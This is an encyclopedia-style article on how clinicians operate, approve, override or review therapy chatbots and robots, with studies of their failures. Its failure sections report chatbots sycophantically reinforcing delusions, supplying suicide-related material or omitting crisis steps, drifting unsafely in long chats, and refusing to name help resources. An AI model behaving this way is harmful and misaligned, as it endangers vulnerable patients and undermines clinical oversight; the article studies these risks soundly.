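# Clinician Control of Therapeutic Conversational Agents: Remote Operation, Override and Oversight During Treatment

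## Therapeutic conversational agents and the degrees of clinician control

Therapeutic conversational agents are computer programs that talk with patients in ordinary language as part of treatment, by text or speech, with or without a face or body. They are used in psychotherapy, autism therapy, speech therapy and related care. Some run entirely by themselves, while others speak only the lines that a person in the next room picks for them. In between, the software does most of the talking, and a clinician can approve, change, interrupt or later correct it. The arrangement determines who is treating the patient at a given moment and how much of a mistake the patient sees before anyone can act.

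The simplest agents are text chatbots. Woebot, a smartphone app released in 2017 and since withdrawn, exchanged short typed messages with users and guided them through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour. People wrote Woebot's replies in advance, and the software chose among them. Most current therapy chatbots instead generate replies with a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text. Nobody reads these replies before the patient does unless someone has arranged to review them first.

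Other agents are virtual characters, animated figures on a screen that speak and listen. *Conversational Agents in Therapeutic Interventions for Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Catania, Spitale and Garzotto, 2021) describes one called Rachel, who looks like a woman. Emily Mower and colleagues designed Rachel in 2011 to help autistic children make up stories with emotional content, and tried the character out with two children.

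Talking robots are conversational agents with a body. Most of those used in therapy are socially assistive robots, which help people through social interaction, such as talk and gesture, rather than physical labour. The most common is NAO, a 58-centimetre-tall humanoid that appears in 10 of the 24 studies Catania, Spitale and Garzotto surveyed.

An agent with a physical body is harder for a person to operate. In the research methods guide *Researching interactions between humans and machines*, Greussing, Gaiser and colleagues (2022) note that a person can easily stand in for a chatbot, even in an online experiment, but a robot that talks and moves may need one operator for its speech and another for its motion.

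### Six degrees of control

Therapeutic conversational agents range from those a clinician controls entirely to those that run without a clinician. They differ in when a person can intervene, and therefore in whether the patient has already heard or read the message by then.

| Degree of control | Who acts | When the clinician acts | Has the patient received the message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full remote operation | The clinician chooses every line and gesture | Before each action | No |
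| Approval of each action | The agent proposes; the clinician accepts, edits or rejects | Before each action | No |
| Override of an autonomous agent | The agent acts; the clinician blocks or replaces single actions | Just before an action or during it | Sometimes, depending on how much warning the clinician gets |
| Takeover on alert | The agent talks alone until an alert brings in the clinician, who then speaks in its place | In mid-conversation | Yes, everything up to the takeover |
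| Review after the event | The agent talks alone; the clinician reads the record | Hours or days later | Yes, all of it |
| No human | The agent | Never | Yes, all of it |

In remote operation, a person chooses in real time what the agent says or does, from the same room or elsewhere. Many operators pick from a list of prepared lines rather than composing each sentence. This is faster, but it leaves them without a suitable reply when a patient brings up something the list doesn't cover.

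When a clinician must approve each action, the agent drafts a message and waits. This is human-in-the-loop control in the narrow sense, which requires a person to review or approve every output. Many people use the phrase for any human control, so a company that advertises a chatbot with "a human in the loop" may mean line-by-line approval or an occasional audit, which doesn't guarantee that anyone read a message before it was sent.

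In an override, a clinician replaces or blocks a single action of the agent. Engineers group override with approval as supervised autonomy, in which the agent selects its own actions while a clinician watches and can change or stop each one. The two differ when the clinician does nothing. If a therapist turns away to calm a crying child, a robot that needs approval for each message stays silent, while one subject only to override keeps talking unsupervised. If the screen displays the agent's next line a few seconds ahead, the therapist can stop it. Otherwise, the therapist can only cut the agent off mid-sentence or correct what it said afterwards.

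Both arrangements depend on a person paying attention, and psychologists describe two ways attention can fail. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. For example, a clinician who has approved forty sensible drafts may approve the next one without reading it carefully. Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to spot rare events the longer they keep watch, and it is a risk in any arrangement where the agent is nearly always right.

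In a takeover, the clinician replaces the agent as the speaker for part of a conversation. An alert usually prompts the takeover, for instance when software detects a mention of suicide. Takeover is one form of escalation, which means passing a conversation that may involve danger or exceed the agent's role to a person. A clinician can also respond to an escalation by telephoning the patient, without entering the chat. By the time the clinician responds, the patient has read everything the agent wrote before the alert. The patient also reads the agent's reply to the alarming message unless the software is designed to hold that reply until a person arrives.

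A reviewer who reads messages after the agent has sent them cannot take them back, but can contact the patient, correct bad advice and change the system so that it does not repeat the error. Alerts and this kind of review together make up human-on-the-loop control, in which the agent runs by itself while people watch for alerts, review samples and adjust the system.

The bottom row of the table, "no human", refers only to the conversation. Even when an agent is fully autonomous, a therapist may be present and decide when to switch it off. In a study by the same three Italian researchers, therapists had Google Home, a commercial voice assistant in a loudspeaker, for 21 days and used it as they liked in one-to-one sessions with nine children. Nobody steered its answers, but the children's impairments made it hard for them to use the assistant alone, and the researchers concluded that a therapist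 should facilitate the interaction.

### From research method to a way of delivering care

Remote operation came to therapy from laboratory research, under the name Wizard of Oz. Strictly, the term refers to remote operation in which the user believes the agent is acting by itself. The name comes from L. Frank Baum's 1900 novel, in which the wizard turns out to be an ordinary man working tricks from behind a screen. John F. Kelley, then at Johns Hopkins University, applied the name to a research method in the early 1980s while developing a calendar program meant to understand typed English. Kelley first did the missing software's job himself, used what people typed to build the language processor, and withdrew as the program improved.

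Researchers still use the method for much the same reason. As Greussing and colleagues explain, it lets them study how people react to abilities that no product yet has, and it gives them full control over the exchange. However, it takes a good deal of labour and requires deceiving participants. The operator must also keep strictly to a script, since otherwise the system would behave differently for each participant.

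*Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025), a review from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, relays the objection, which Laurel Riek recorded in 2012, that a robot controlled by a person is only a proxy through which two humans communicate, so there is no human-robot interaction to study. Riek also reported ethical concerns for both the user, who is deceived, and the operator, who has to carry out the deception.

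The objection about proxies loses its force when the same set-up is used in a clinic. A therapist who speaks through a robot wants an exchange between two humans, and uses the robot because some patients find it easier to face. The case for a script is also weaker, because a therapist needs to depart from the plan when a child does something unexpected. Deception remains just as serious a concern, because a research participant usually learns the truth within the hour, while a patient may confide in the supposed machine for weeks.

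A robot built in Finland falls about halfway between the two uses. In *I helped build a robot that teaches sign language to children*, Axelsson (2019) describes how the Satakunta health care district wanted to find out whether a robot could teach autistic children assistive sign language, a simplified form of signing for people who speak little or not at all. The technology company Futurice had already built a humanoid robot from InMoov, an open-source design. Three Futurice roboticists, including Axelsson, spent months adapting it with a neuropsychologist, a speech therapist and the district's quality manager. They named it Momo and gave it nimbler hands, a screen on its chest, lights on its arm and a deliberately robotic voice.

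In April 2018, ten children met Momo, a robot that introduced itself and made nine signs, one at a time, for each child to copy. The speech therapist stayed in the room to encourage the children, and held back one boy who kept trying to hug or lunge at the robot. Two roboticists watched the camera feeds next door, and a third stood by for repairs. The therapist made the clinical judgements but did not operate the robot. When a child made a sign correctly, the therapist gestured to the operators through the camera, and they triggered the robot's response, which was a thumbs-up, a "nice try" or nothing.

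Teemu Turunen, who ran the robot, recalls in Futurice's *When Momo the Robot met children* that the only controls were about 300 lines of code, which Turunen switched on and off by hand. A few times Turunen picked the wrong line for the robot to speak or misunderstood Axelsson's directions. At other times the child had to wait uncomfortably long while Turunen searched for the right command, and once the robot needed a restart mid-session. Better software would have prevented many of these problems, but each decision would still have had to pass through another person.

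Seven of the ten children copied at least one sign, and the children looked at the robot 70% of the time. They took between 6 and 28 minutes to finish. These figures suggest only that such sessions are feasible, since Axelsson measured whether the children imitated the signs, not whether they understood them, and no group learned the same signs from a therapist alone. The team waited until the end to tell the children and their companions that people had been operating the robot, Momo, so each session was fully Wizard of Oz.

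Axelsson lists the therapist's commands as one of the open problems. To use the robot in future, the therapist must be able to control it independently, perhaps with a remote control or an interface for programming its behaviour. The survey by Catania and colleagues is slightly misleading when it says that Axelsson and colleagues called for real-time remote control where agents lack it, to give therapists more control during interventions. The robot, Momo, was already remotely controlled throughout, but by people other than the therapist. Giving the therapist the remote control is hard to reconcile with the hope that the robot would do the signing and leave the therapist free to manage the child, because the therapist would take on the work that two roboticists did during the sessions in the town of Ulvila.

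Teachers and clinicians operate some robots themselves. *Non-participatory user-centered design* (2020) describes a humanoid robot with a Wizard of Oz tablet interface for teachers, tested with 31 minimally verbal autistic children in the United Kingdom and Serbia. The children could use tablets to control the robot or respond to it, and the researchers judged that the flexible teacher interface respected the needs of both groups. Remote operation is part of the finished tool rather than a temporary substitute for future software. The same is true of a robotic stuffed animal that *Social robots in cognitive and speech rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy* (Zhaisanbek, Karibzhanova and colleagues, 2025) includes in its review. In what its designers call "wizard mode", a therapist makes it move and chirp. Five of eight children engaged with it more than with ordinary toys adapted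 to work by a switch.

Two cases in the Karlsruhe review involve full conversation. In one, from 2021, a caregiver answered autistic children through a robot much as in a normal session. In the other, from 2020, a caregiver visited and chatted with elderly people every day through a robot in their homes, which showed the caregiver's face on its display. The second robot was remotely operated, but it was not a Wizard of Oz system because people could see who was speaking. Remote operation in care therefore doesn't require hiding the operator, as it does in an experiment on people's reactions to machines.

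### How common each arrangement is

Reviewers' counts of these arrangements depend heavily on their definitions. Catania and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2011 and June 2021 on agents for neurodevelopmental disorders, conditions such as autism that begin in childhood. They kept 24 studies with 367 participants, 266 of whom had such a disorder. All the agents took spoken input, so the review doesn't cover text chatbots, and 19 of the studies used robots.

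They classify an agent as *automated* if it works autonomously, *semi-automated* if it is generally autonomous but needs real-time human control for some scenarios or functions, and *controlled* if it depends entirely on a person's decisions and actions. Nine studies used a Wizard of Oz prototype, four a semi-autonomous agent and ten an autonomous one; one paper gave too little information to tell. A person, not necessarily a clinician, controlled at least part of the agent in 13 of the 23 classifiable studies. The survey defines Wizard of Oz prototypes as mock-ups under the manual control of "a researcher or designer", and Momo fits this definition.

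Catania and colleagues recommend that future research concentrate on autonomous agents, because testing an agent with a hidden human operator reveals little about what the machine can do with these patients. They would keep this method, known as Wizard of Oz, for questions that do not depend on the technology, such as what shape the agent should have. This is sound advice for research, but it leaves open whether a clinic should remove the operator once the machine can manage alone.

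The Karlsruhe review covers more recent work, from January 2019 to July 2023, and points to much more autonomy. Of its 70 publications, 48 (68.6%) used fully autonomous robots, 12 (17.1%) semi-autonomous and 10 (14.3%) non-autonomous ones. This is weak evidence of a trend because the reviewers searched for papers that mention machine learning or artificial intelligence, which favours automated robots, as they acknowledge. Also, fewer than half of the publications concern health; the rest include studies of robot waiters and a talking shopping cart.

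A robot counts as fully autonomous if it does all of its own sensing and acting, even if it is a very simple machine that only recites prewritten lines. In 43.4% of the publications whose robots used speech or sounds, the robots could not hear.

In the 22 publications where a person operated the robot, the operators were researchers in nine, the users themselves in eight, and field professionals in only five. These professionals included therapists and caregivers, but also hotel staff and police officers. In two of those five publications, the professionals let the user know that a person was operating the robot.

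The balance of control between therapist and robot is quite different for children with cerebral palsy, a movement disorder that often also impairs speech and learning. Zhaisanbek and colleagues reviewed 20 studies from 2015 to 2025 and classed 10 as therapist-led, 9 as mixed, and 2 as fully autonomous or unspecified. These add up to 21, so one study must count twice. In the mixed studies, therapists typically set the goals and the robot guided the exercises. With NAOTherapist, a version of the NAO robot for arm exercises, clinicians tailor a plan to the child, and the robot then runs the session's imitation and memory games by itself.

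The two reviews' counts of autonomous studies, 2 of 20 and 48 of 70, can both be right because the reviews define autonomy differently. Zhaisanbek and colleagues classify interventions by who leads the session, so they call one therapist-led when the robot is manually controlled or runs a fixed script without adapting to the child. The Karlsruhe reviewers look at who controls the robot's movements, and would class the scripted robot as fully autonomous.

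All three counts record whether a robot needs a person in order to work, not whether a person has the right to intervene. The Karlsruhe reviewers say they credit a function to the robot when either it or a human can handle it, because the human is optional. They would therefore count a robot that a therapist could override at any second among their 48 autonomous ones. As a result, these surveys don't show how much supervised autonomy of this kind exists in therapy.

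Across the 70 publications, robots held truly open-ended conversations only when a human spoke through them. Large language models have since made such conversation easier to automate, so a person is needed less, and a clinician at the controls now contributes judgement more than fluency. Researchers have seldom explained what they wanted the person to contribute. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* discusses a 2022 review of social robots by Elbeleidy and colleagues, which found that researchers rarely give any reason for the level of autonomy they choose.

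## Why clinicians want to be able to intervene

Clinicians ask for control over an agent because they fear it may mishear a child, overlook a threat of suicide or agree with a delusion. The usefulness of this control depends on how often agents still make such mistakes and whether a person could stop them before they reach the patient.

Researchers know much more about what chatbots write than about how it affects people. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) screened 3,137 articles and kept 119. Thirty-two were conceptual papers, which together named 22 kinds of harm but did not establish how often any of them occurs. Of the 29 papers on mental health support, 18 tested chatbots on invented cases or fixed questions, and only two examined exchanges between patients and a chatbot.

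Trials of therapy chatbots don't fill this gap. Diel and colleagues point out that these trials typically have clinical oversight or extra safeguards, while much of the reported harm involves people using general-purpose chatbots alone. If a trial reports no harm, human oversight may be partly responsible.

### Failures and how often they occur

A voice agent usually converts the patient's speech to text and then answers the text. Speech recognition software trained mostly on fluent adults works poorly for children who slur words or leave out sounds, so the agent may reply smoothly to something the child never said. Better language models help only a little, because they can only guess what the child said from the garbled text. The risk is greatest in speech and autism therapy, where difficulty with speech is often part of the reason for treatment. This risk is one reason a therapist may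 need to stay in the room, as Catania and colleagues concluded after children struggled with Google Home. The 2026 tests described below all use typed text, so they don't measure this failure.

In simulated conversations, newer AI models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, the crudest failure in handling suicide risk, and they directed users to human help more often than older models did. Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published these results in August 2026. They come from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 model variants, the newest from July 2026.

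Models still often give incomplete help to people in crisis. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of each conversation and revised a machine-drafted checklist of what a good reply should contain, with more marks for the most important items. The median model earned 71.4% of the marks and the best earned 88.4%. Of the replies that met every criterion for recognising the crisis, 35.3% left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service.

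Most of these incomplete conversations still offered a route to help adequate to the danger. The researchers examined 200 of them and found that 8% did not, or roughly three in every hundred recognised crises. Models were weaker at calming the person down. The median model met 46% of the criteria for de-escalation, and models did no better when the danger was more immediate. One model returned no text at all in 34.2% of conversations with a pattern of escalation but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide, apparently because a safety filter was triggered by agitation but not by suicide plans.

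Models also still help with requests that should be treated as warning signs. Transluce found that recent models would write fiction about suicide when the details suggested that the user was the main character, and would occasionally help with farewell notes. Axios reported, in *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), that a model may now urge the user to seek support and supply the dangerous material in the same reply. This is better than supplying the material without comment, but an automatic check that only looks for a crisis number would still pass the reply.

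A clinic can't assume that an update will make its agent safer. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports that, on one set of self-harm prompts, 12% of GPT-5's responses were harmful, compared with 44% of GPT-5.1's and 29% of GPT-5.2's. Transluce and *Beyond Simulations* used different prompts and different definitions of harm, so their results can both be right.

Stigma is harder to track. Language models learn from text that contains ordinary prejudices about mental illness, and can repeat them in their answers. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Jared Moore and colleagues found that models, including larger and newer ones, expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions. Their multiple-choice test recorded the models' answers but not the reasoning behind them, so *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover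 Mental Health Stigma* (2026) had models write out their reasoning and used clinical expertise to classify the stigma in it. Neither study shows whether stigma has declined in the models of late 2026.

The reason models agree with delusions is well understood. Developers train models to give replies that users like, and users like agreement, so models tend towards sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong. Someone who suspects a conspiracy gets confirmation, returns with a stronger version and gets that confirmed too. The newest models do this much less often. In Transluce's simulations, they reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5.

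Results from real transcripts are similar, with more exceptions. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) collected chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. It replayed 589 stretches of these conversations to current models and used another model to score each new reply. GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, in 15.6% of its replies. The rate for GPT-4o was about 50%, worse than the 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Among Anthropic's Claude models, the larger Opus 4.7 was about twice as likely as Haiku 4.5 to write as if it had a personal relationship with the user (27.0% against 13.6%).

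Long conversations make several of these problems worse. A language model's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so each indulgent answer influences the ones that follow. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the conversation history, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*, found the same drift within ten exchanges. In 810 conversations, they had one model play users with conditions such as depression, psychosis or mania and try to draw nine chatbots into unsafe replies. Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply with simulated mania and psychosis. Newer versions behaved better than older ones from the same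 company, except for xAI's Grok.

*DistressBench* adds 20 transcripts of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one small Google model fail. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often sycophancy. Scores on its ordinary test were lower for conversations of several turns (68.5%) than for single messages (74.2%), but the longer conversations may have been harder for reasons other than length.

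An agent built on a general-purpose model can give advice outside its role because, unless a developer restricts it, the model answers questions about medication as readily as questions about breathing exercises. The American Psychological Association (2025) observes that people often use general-purpose chatbots for mental health care, although developers did not create them for that purpose. Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, warn that patients may mistake the output for professional advice.

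According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a team led by Rachel Draelos had 16 physicians grade four chatbots' answers to 222 patient-style questions. The physicians rated between 21.6% and 43.2% of the answers problematic, depending on the chatbot, and 13.5% of GPT-4o's unsafe. The questions covered general medicine, women's health and children's health, and companies have since replaced these models, so the rates are a poor guide to how a therapy agent performs in late 2026. But recent models still rarely state their limits. In *DistressBench*, 22 of the 25 models met no more than 11% of the criteria for safety disclaimers, although one reached 84.6%.

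OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most tests concentrate on emergencies and so leave the rest of mental health conversation poorly understood. The rest includes most of what happens in an ordinary therapy session, where a poor reply wastes an hour or undermines an exercise but nobody's life is at stake.

### The argument for a professional at the controls

The best-known argument for human operation comes from robotics and predates ChatGPT. Elbeleidy, Mott and Williams (2022) reviewed five years of research on human-robot interaction to see how much autonomy researchers gave socially assistive robots, how much they envisioned for the future, and why. Researchers overwhelmingly developed and envisioned autonomous robots, and seldom explained why.

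The three authors then compared this pattern with published guidelines for deciding how autonomous a robot should be. For many kinds of assistive work, the guidelines seemed to call for something closer to remote operation. They add that an operated robot has two users, the patient and the operator, so a study that measures only the patient's response misses half of what determines whether the robot is usable. They want the next five years of research to focus on remote operation and operators.

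Patients in therapy do things that no designer foresaw, and a therapist who has known a child for a year can tell a playful refusal from the start of a meltdown. Much of that knowledge isn't written down, so a developer can't build it into the agent in advance. A professional who chose the agent's words can also answer for them afterwards, whereas with an autonomous agent the clinic and the developer can each blame the other.

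An autonomous agent also applies its developer's decisions about treatment in every session, such as how quickly to mention a crisis line or how firmly to contradict a false belief. These are clinical judgements, and developers and clinicians don't always agree on them. Rein and colleagues showed models their own deficient replies beside better ones and asked which was the better message to send. For 85% of the lost marks, the model identified the better reply only when told the clinicians' criterion. Where the missing item was a step towards help, the models explicitly defended leaving it out in 39.4% of their written justifications.

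The models may sometimes be right not to give a telephone number, since a patient who mentions a dark mood doesn't always need one. But a clinic that uses an autonomous agent leaves that decision to the developer, and the jump from 12% to 44% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 suggests how much the agent's behavior can change from one version to the next. A clinician who can override the agent can make the decision instead.

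In a separate paper on autism therapy, Elbeleidy writes that therapists already operate these robots, because therapy is sensitive and autonomous robots are not yet good enough. Professionals seldom operate the robots in published experiments, but those experiments do not reflect clinical practice well. Elbeleidy, Mott and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people who had used robots in this kind of work, and say that research built around autonomous robots leaves out the therapists and educators who operate them.

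Language models have weakened the technological part of this argument since 2022, but not the parts about responsibility and clinical authority. Still, Elbeleidy and colleagues reason from guidelines and a survey of papers, so their argument can't establish that patients do better when a professional operates the robot.

### The case for letting the agent work alone

There are too few clinicians to watch over these agents. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a global median of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people. If all 13 spent a 40-hour week supervising agents, and only one person in fifty needed care, each patient would get about 15 minutes a week, and the workers would have no time for anything else. Demand is already far higher than one person in fifty. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use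 chatbots for their mental health, though some of the surveys covered only people who already used chatbots. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that more than a million ChatGPT users show signs of severe mental distress.

Many patients want help at night or between appointments. A rule that therapy agents may run only while a clinician is watching is meant to protect these patients, but it would probably lead them to use a general-purpose chatbot instead, which is less suitable and also unsupervised.

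A purpose-built agent may also prevent more harm than a supervisor could. In *Beyond Simulations*, the therapy app Ash gave harmful responses to 0.4% of the self-harm prompts and 8.4% of the eating disorder prompts, compared with 12% to 44% and 18% to 58% for the three GPT-5 models. This may be partly because Ash answers fewer questions directly. On a separate set of 30 questions about suicide, it gave direct answers only 11% of the time, compared with 54% to 68% for the GPT-5 models.

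An agent can give few harmful responses and still turn away a person who asks for help. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a RAND Corporation test in which ChatGPT would not directly answer a question about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Even so, the wide gap between Ash and the general models suggests that design matters a great deal, and a good design works on every message at any hour.

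Human judgement is also less consistent than the case for supervision assumes. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate how concerning chatbots' replies were, two clinicians' ratings of the same reply correlated at only 0.41, while a clinician's and an automated judge's correlated at 0.49. In *DistressBench*, a panel of three models likewise agreed with individual clinicians more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another. Another program, rather than a person, could therefore catch bad replies, and it wouldn't tire as people do. This is probably the strongest technical argument against human monitoring. But clinicians wrote or approved the standards that the automated judges applied, and the judges had access only to a transcript, not to the patient.

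Autonomy can also offer privacy. Elbeleidy's interview study notes that robots let children interact without possible judgement by other people. A patient who knows that a therapist is reading along loses some of that freedom. But an unsupervised chatbot sends the same disclosures to a company, and the conceptual papers reviewed by Diel and colleagues mentioned data security more often than any other risk.

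Therapy robots can also be difficult to operate. Momo needed two roboticists to operate it, and they still kept children waiting. Elbeleidy (2024), who calls professionals who operate therapy robots "care wizards", ran usability tests with specialists new to the work and found that the technology was too complicated for many purposes and lacked material suited to their field. Interviews with experienced operators suggested that they probably also did a lot of unseen work writing content for the robot. Therapists could use that time to treat other patients, so even if human support improves results for those who receive it, a health service has to weigh that gain against the needs of patients who would otherwise get nothing.

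### What a clinician could stop in time

Live control works best on mistakes that a clinician can see in the agent's next message. For example, if the robot mishears a child's "bath" as "path", a therapist in the room who heard the child can spot the error on the screen and correct it before the robot answers. A supervisor elsewhere who reads only the transcript would miss the error, because a conversation about a path also makes sense.

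Most of the failures around suicide are also visible. A clinician who approves each message can add a crisis service that the agent left out, and one who can take over can respond when a filter has blocked the agent's reply. The clinician's advantage is greatest when a request is disguised. A request for a short story about a man who puts his affairs in order looks harmless by itself, but not to someone who knows that the patient attempted suicide in March. The arrangement has to ensure that this person sees the message before the reply goes out, but clinicians have limited attention even when there are enough of them.

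Intervening can only partly address delusions. A clinician can block a reply that confirms a conspiracy, but it is harder to object to a warm one. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the highest risk where ordinarily supportive replies reinforced the simulated user's problem. For example, a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder who receives reassurance may come to need it every hour. Each message would seem acceptable on its own, so the clinician has to judge the direction of the conversation.

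It is uncertain when clinicians should intervene. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that intervening as a conversation began to escalate reduced concerning behaviour. In many of their conversations the risk built up gradually, which leaves time to act, but in others it appeared after the first exchange and stayed high. Clinicians may also disagree about when to step in. In *DistressBench*, clinicians marked which turns of a conversation were unsafe, and their agreement was barely above chance, although they agreed fairly well about the final reply. Two supervisors watching the same conversation gradually worsen might therefore intervene at different times, or one might not intervene at all.

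A supervisor may also miss an agent's stigma toward mental illness. They can delete an insulting phrase, but can't see that the agent would have explored chest pain more thoroughly in a patient without a mental illness. Clinicians also hold prejudices about mental illness, and a supervisor who shares the agent's assumption has no reason to correct it.

Dependence on an agent develops over weeks, and often no single message causes it. Of the 36 papers on dependence that Diel and colleagues reviewed, 19 measured dependence and distress at a single moment and so can't separate cause from effect. One study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. If that pattern holds, the warning sign is a lonely patient who talks to the agent for longer every night. A clinician who reads weekly usage figures could notice this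 and raise it at the next appointment, while one who approves each reply as it comes might not. Patients can also grow attached to a robot even when a therapist supplies everything it says.

Live control helps least when the treatment plan is wrong. Suppose a clinician mistakes obsessive-compulsive disorder for general anxiety and sets up the agent to offer soothing messages whenever the patient worries. The clinician reads every message and approves them all because they follow the plan. Only someone who questions the diagnosis can stop this, such as a colleague who reviews the case, or the clinician a month later, when the patient is no better.

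## Full remote operation: the therapist speaks through the agent

Full remote operation avoids most of the failures of autonomous agents because a person chooses every line. The main difficulty is speed, since the operator has to understand the patient, find suitable words and get them to the patient while they still fit the conversation.

### One turn of the conversation

A turn begins when the patient speaks. An operator in the same room hears the patient directly, while an operator elsewhere relies on a microphone and camera, or sometimes on silent video and an automatic transcript. The operator decides on a reply, then presses a button for a prepared line, types a new line or speaks into a microphone. If the reply is text, a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The system moves the agent's mouth and face to match the speech.

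Any of these steps can introduce an error. The transcript may contain a wrong word, an operator in a hurry may press the wrong button (as happened with Momo), and the synthesiser may mispronounce a line that looks correct on the screen. Each step also takes time, and people notice small delays in speech. In everyday conversation, one person typically starts to answer about 200 milliseconds after the other stops.

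Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026) cite that figure in *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, where they also measured how long robot operators took. They recruited five people who had performed on stage or in public but had never operated a robot, and gave each an hour's practice. The operators then spoke through Furhat, a robotic head with a projected face, in five-minute conversations about ethical dilemmas, such as whether robots should be judges. Each of the 25 users talked to the robot three times, and the operator had different controls each time.

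| Controls | What the operator receives | How the operator replies | Average gap before the robot answers | Changes of speaker at which the robot interrupts | Operator's workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen without sound | Video and an automatic transcript | Prepared lines, occasional typing | 6.70 seconds | 18% | 3.18 |
| Screen with sound | Video and live sound | Prepared lines, occasional typing | 2.69 seconds | 14% | 3.09 |
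| Virtual reality headset | 3D video and live sound | Own voice, face and head movements | 2.27 seconds | 6% | 4.04 |

Letting the operator hear the user live shortened the robot's response delay the most, by four seconds, even though the operator still used the same buttons. This was probably because operators no longer had to wait for a transcript and could hear when someone was about to finish. Replacing the buttons with the operator's own voice shortened the delay by only another 0.42 seconds, which could be chance. A clinic that wants its robot to answer faster should therefore first make sure that the operator can hear the patient well.

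Even the shortest average gap was about eleven times as long as the everyday one, but the controls were not the only cause. The users had no controls to operate, yet they took between 1.7 and 2.0 seconds to answer the robot. Ethical dilemmas take some thought, and the users may also have slowed down to match the robot.

Users liked the robot best when the operator wore the headset. They also talked for longer, averaging 123 seconds compared with 93 when the operator had no sound, which a therapist would usually welcome. However, the headset gave the robot a human voice and natural expressions as well as quicker replies, so the experiment can't show which of these features users liked. The headset was also the most demanding of the three setups for operators. One said it brought a greater sense of responsibility, and another felt more comfortable when unable to hear the users. Because the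 study had five operators and no patients, it is a better guide to the effects of delay than to how a trained therapist would cope.

### A therapist with a tablet

The non-profit organisation Fine Art Miracles provides a rare documented example of remote operation in ordinary therapy. By 2021 it had used robots for seven years, with more than 200 children in classrooms. Its programmes for children with special needs last eight weeks, with a weekly 45-minute session at the children's school. A therapist sits in a circle with the children and a robot, which greets them, asks questions and leads a lesson on a topic such as teamwork or taking turns. The therapist uses a tablet, in full view of the group, to choose everything the robot says.

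The tablet runs PEERbots, a free, open-source program. Buttons fill the middle of the screen, and the robot speaks a button's line when the therapist presses it. A panel on the left lists collections of buttons, usually one for each lesson. On the right, the therapist can write or change the last selected button's line and the facial expression and colour that go with it. Controls at the bottom connect the robot and move it.

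In *Analyzing Teleoperation Interface Usage of Robots in Therapy for Children with Autism*, Elbeleidy, Rosen and colleagues (2021) studied the organisation's files from a therapist's sessions with two groups of autistic children aged six to nine. The collections of prepared lines held 512 different lines, and the logs of what the robot said held 486. Some lines may appear in only one set, so these totals don't show how many prepared lines went unused.

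Three people sorted every line by its apparent purpose and arrived at five types:

- Rapport-building lines greet the children, ask how they are and say goodbye.
- Lesson content gives information and asks questions, for example about other words for "proud".
- Feedback praises or gently criticises an answer, as in "Great job".
- Attention management brings a child back to the topic or asks whose turn it is.
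- Ignorance responses are stock replies for remarks the therapist had not prepared for, such as "Good question let me think about that".

The robot could respond more flexibly to a child's mood than to a child's ideas. The therapist had buttons for responding to good news, responding to bad news and asking to hear more after a question such as "how are you today?", but usually had only praise or mild criticism to choose from after a question about the lesson. A child who said something original about teamwork might hear "awesome" or a stock reply unless the therapist typed an answer or spoke in person.

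The files also contain a lot of repetitive writing. Feedback made up 18% of the prepared lines and 15% of those spoken, and a single collection might contain "great", "good job" and "awesome", each placed near the questions it was meant to follow. Some lines spell "I" as "eye" to suit the speech synthesiser.

Elbeleidy and colleagues recommend that the program have a separate view for each type of line, make it easy to switch between views, and keep feedback accessible at all times. They also recommend placeholders in prepared lines, so that a therapist can adapt them to a particular child during the session, and suggestions for what to say next, such as feedback after a question. Finally, they want a box where the therapist can type a line for immediate use without saving it.

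They hope that suggestions would allow less experienced therapists, or even parents, to operate the robot. That seems optimistic, because the operator would find lines faster but would still have to judge whether each one suits the child, and a parent without training may accept whatever the program suggests.

The logs contain only the robot's speech and the time between lines. During a twenty-second pause, a child may have been telling a long story, the therapist may have been talking, or the right button may have been hard to find. The logs also don't show whether a stock reply followed a profound question or filled time for a slow operator. The logs are good evidence of what therapists prepare and use, but not of how well the robot's answers fitted what the children said.

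### What operators say they need

The operators' accounts fill some of this gap. *Beyond the Session* (Elbeleidy, Mott and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with six credentialed therapists, one educator and two people without such credentials who had run the same kind of sessions. The researchers found these nine people through a collaborator who builds the robots, and 13 of the 22 people approached did not take part. The group probably likes robots more than most therapists do, so its complaints are more persuasive than its praise.

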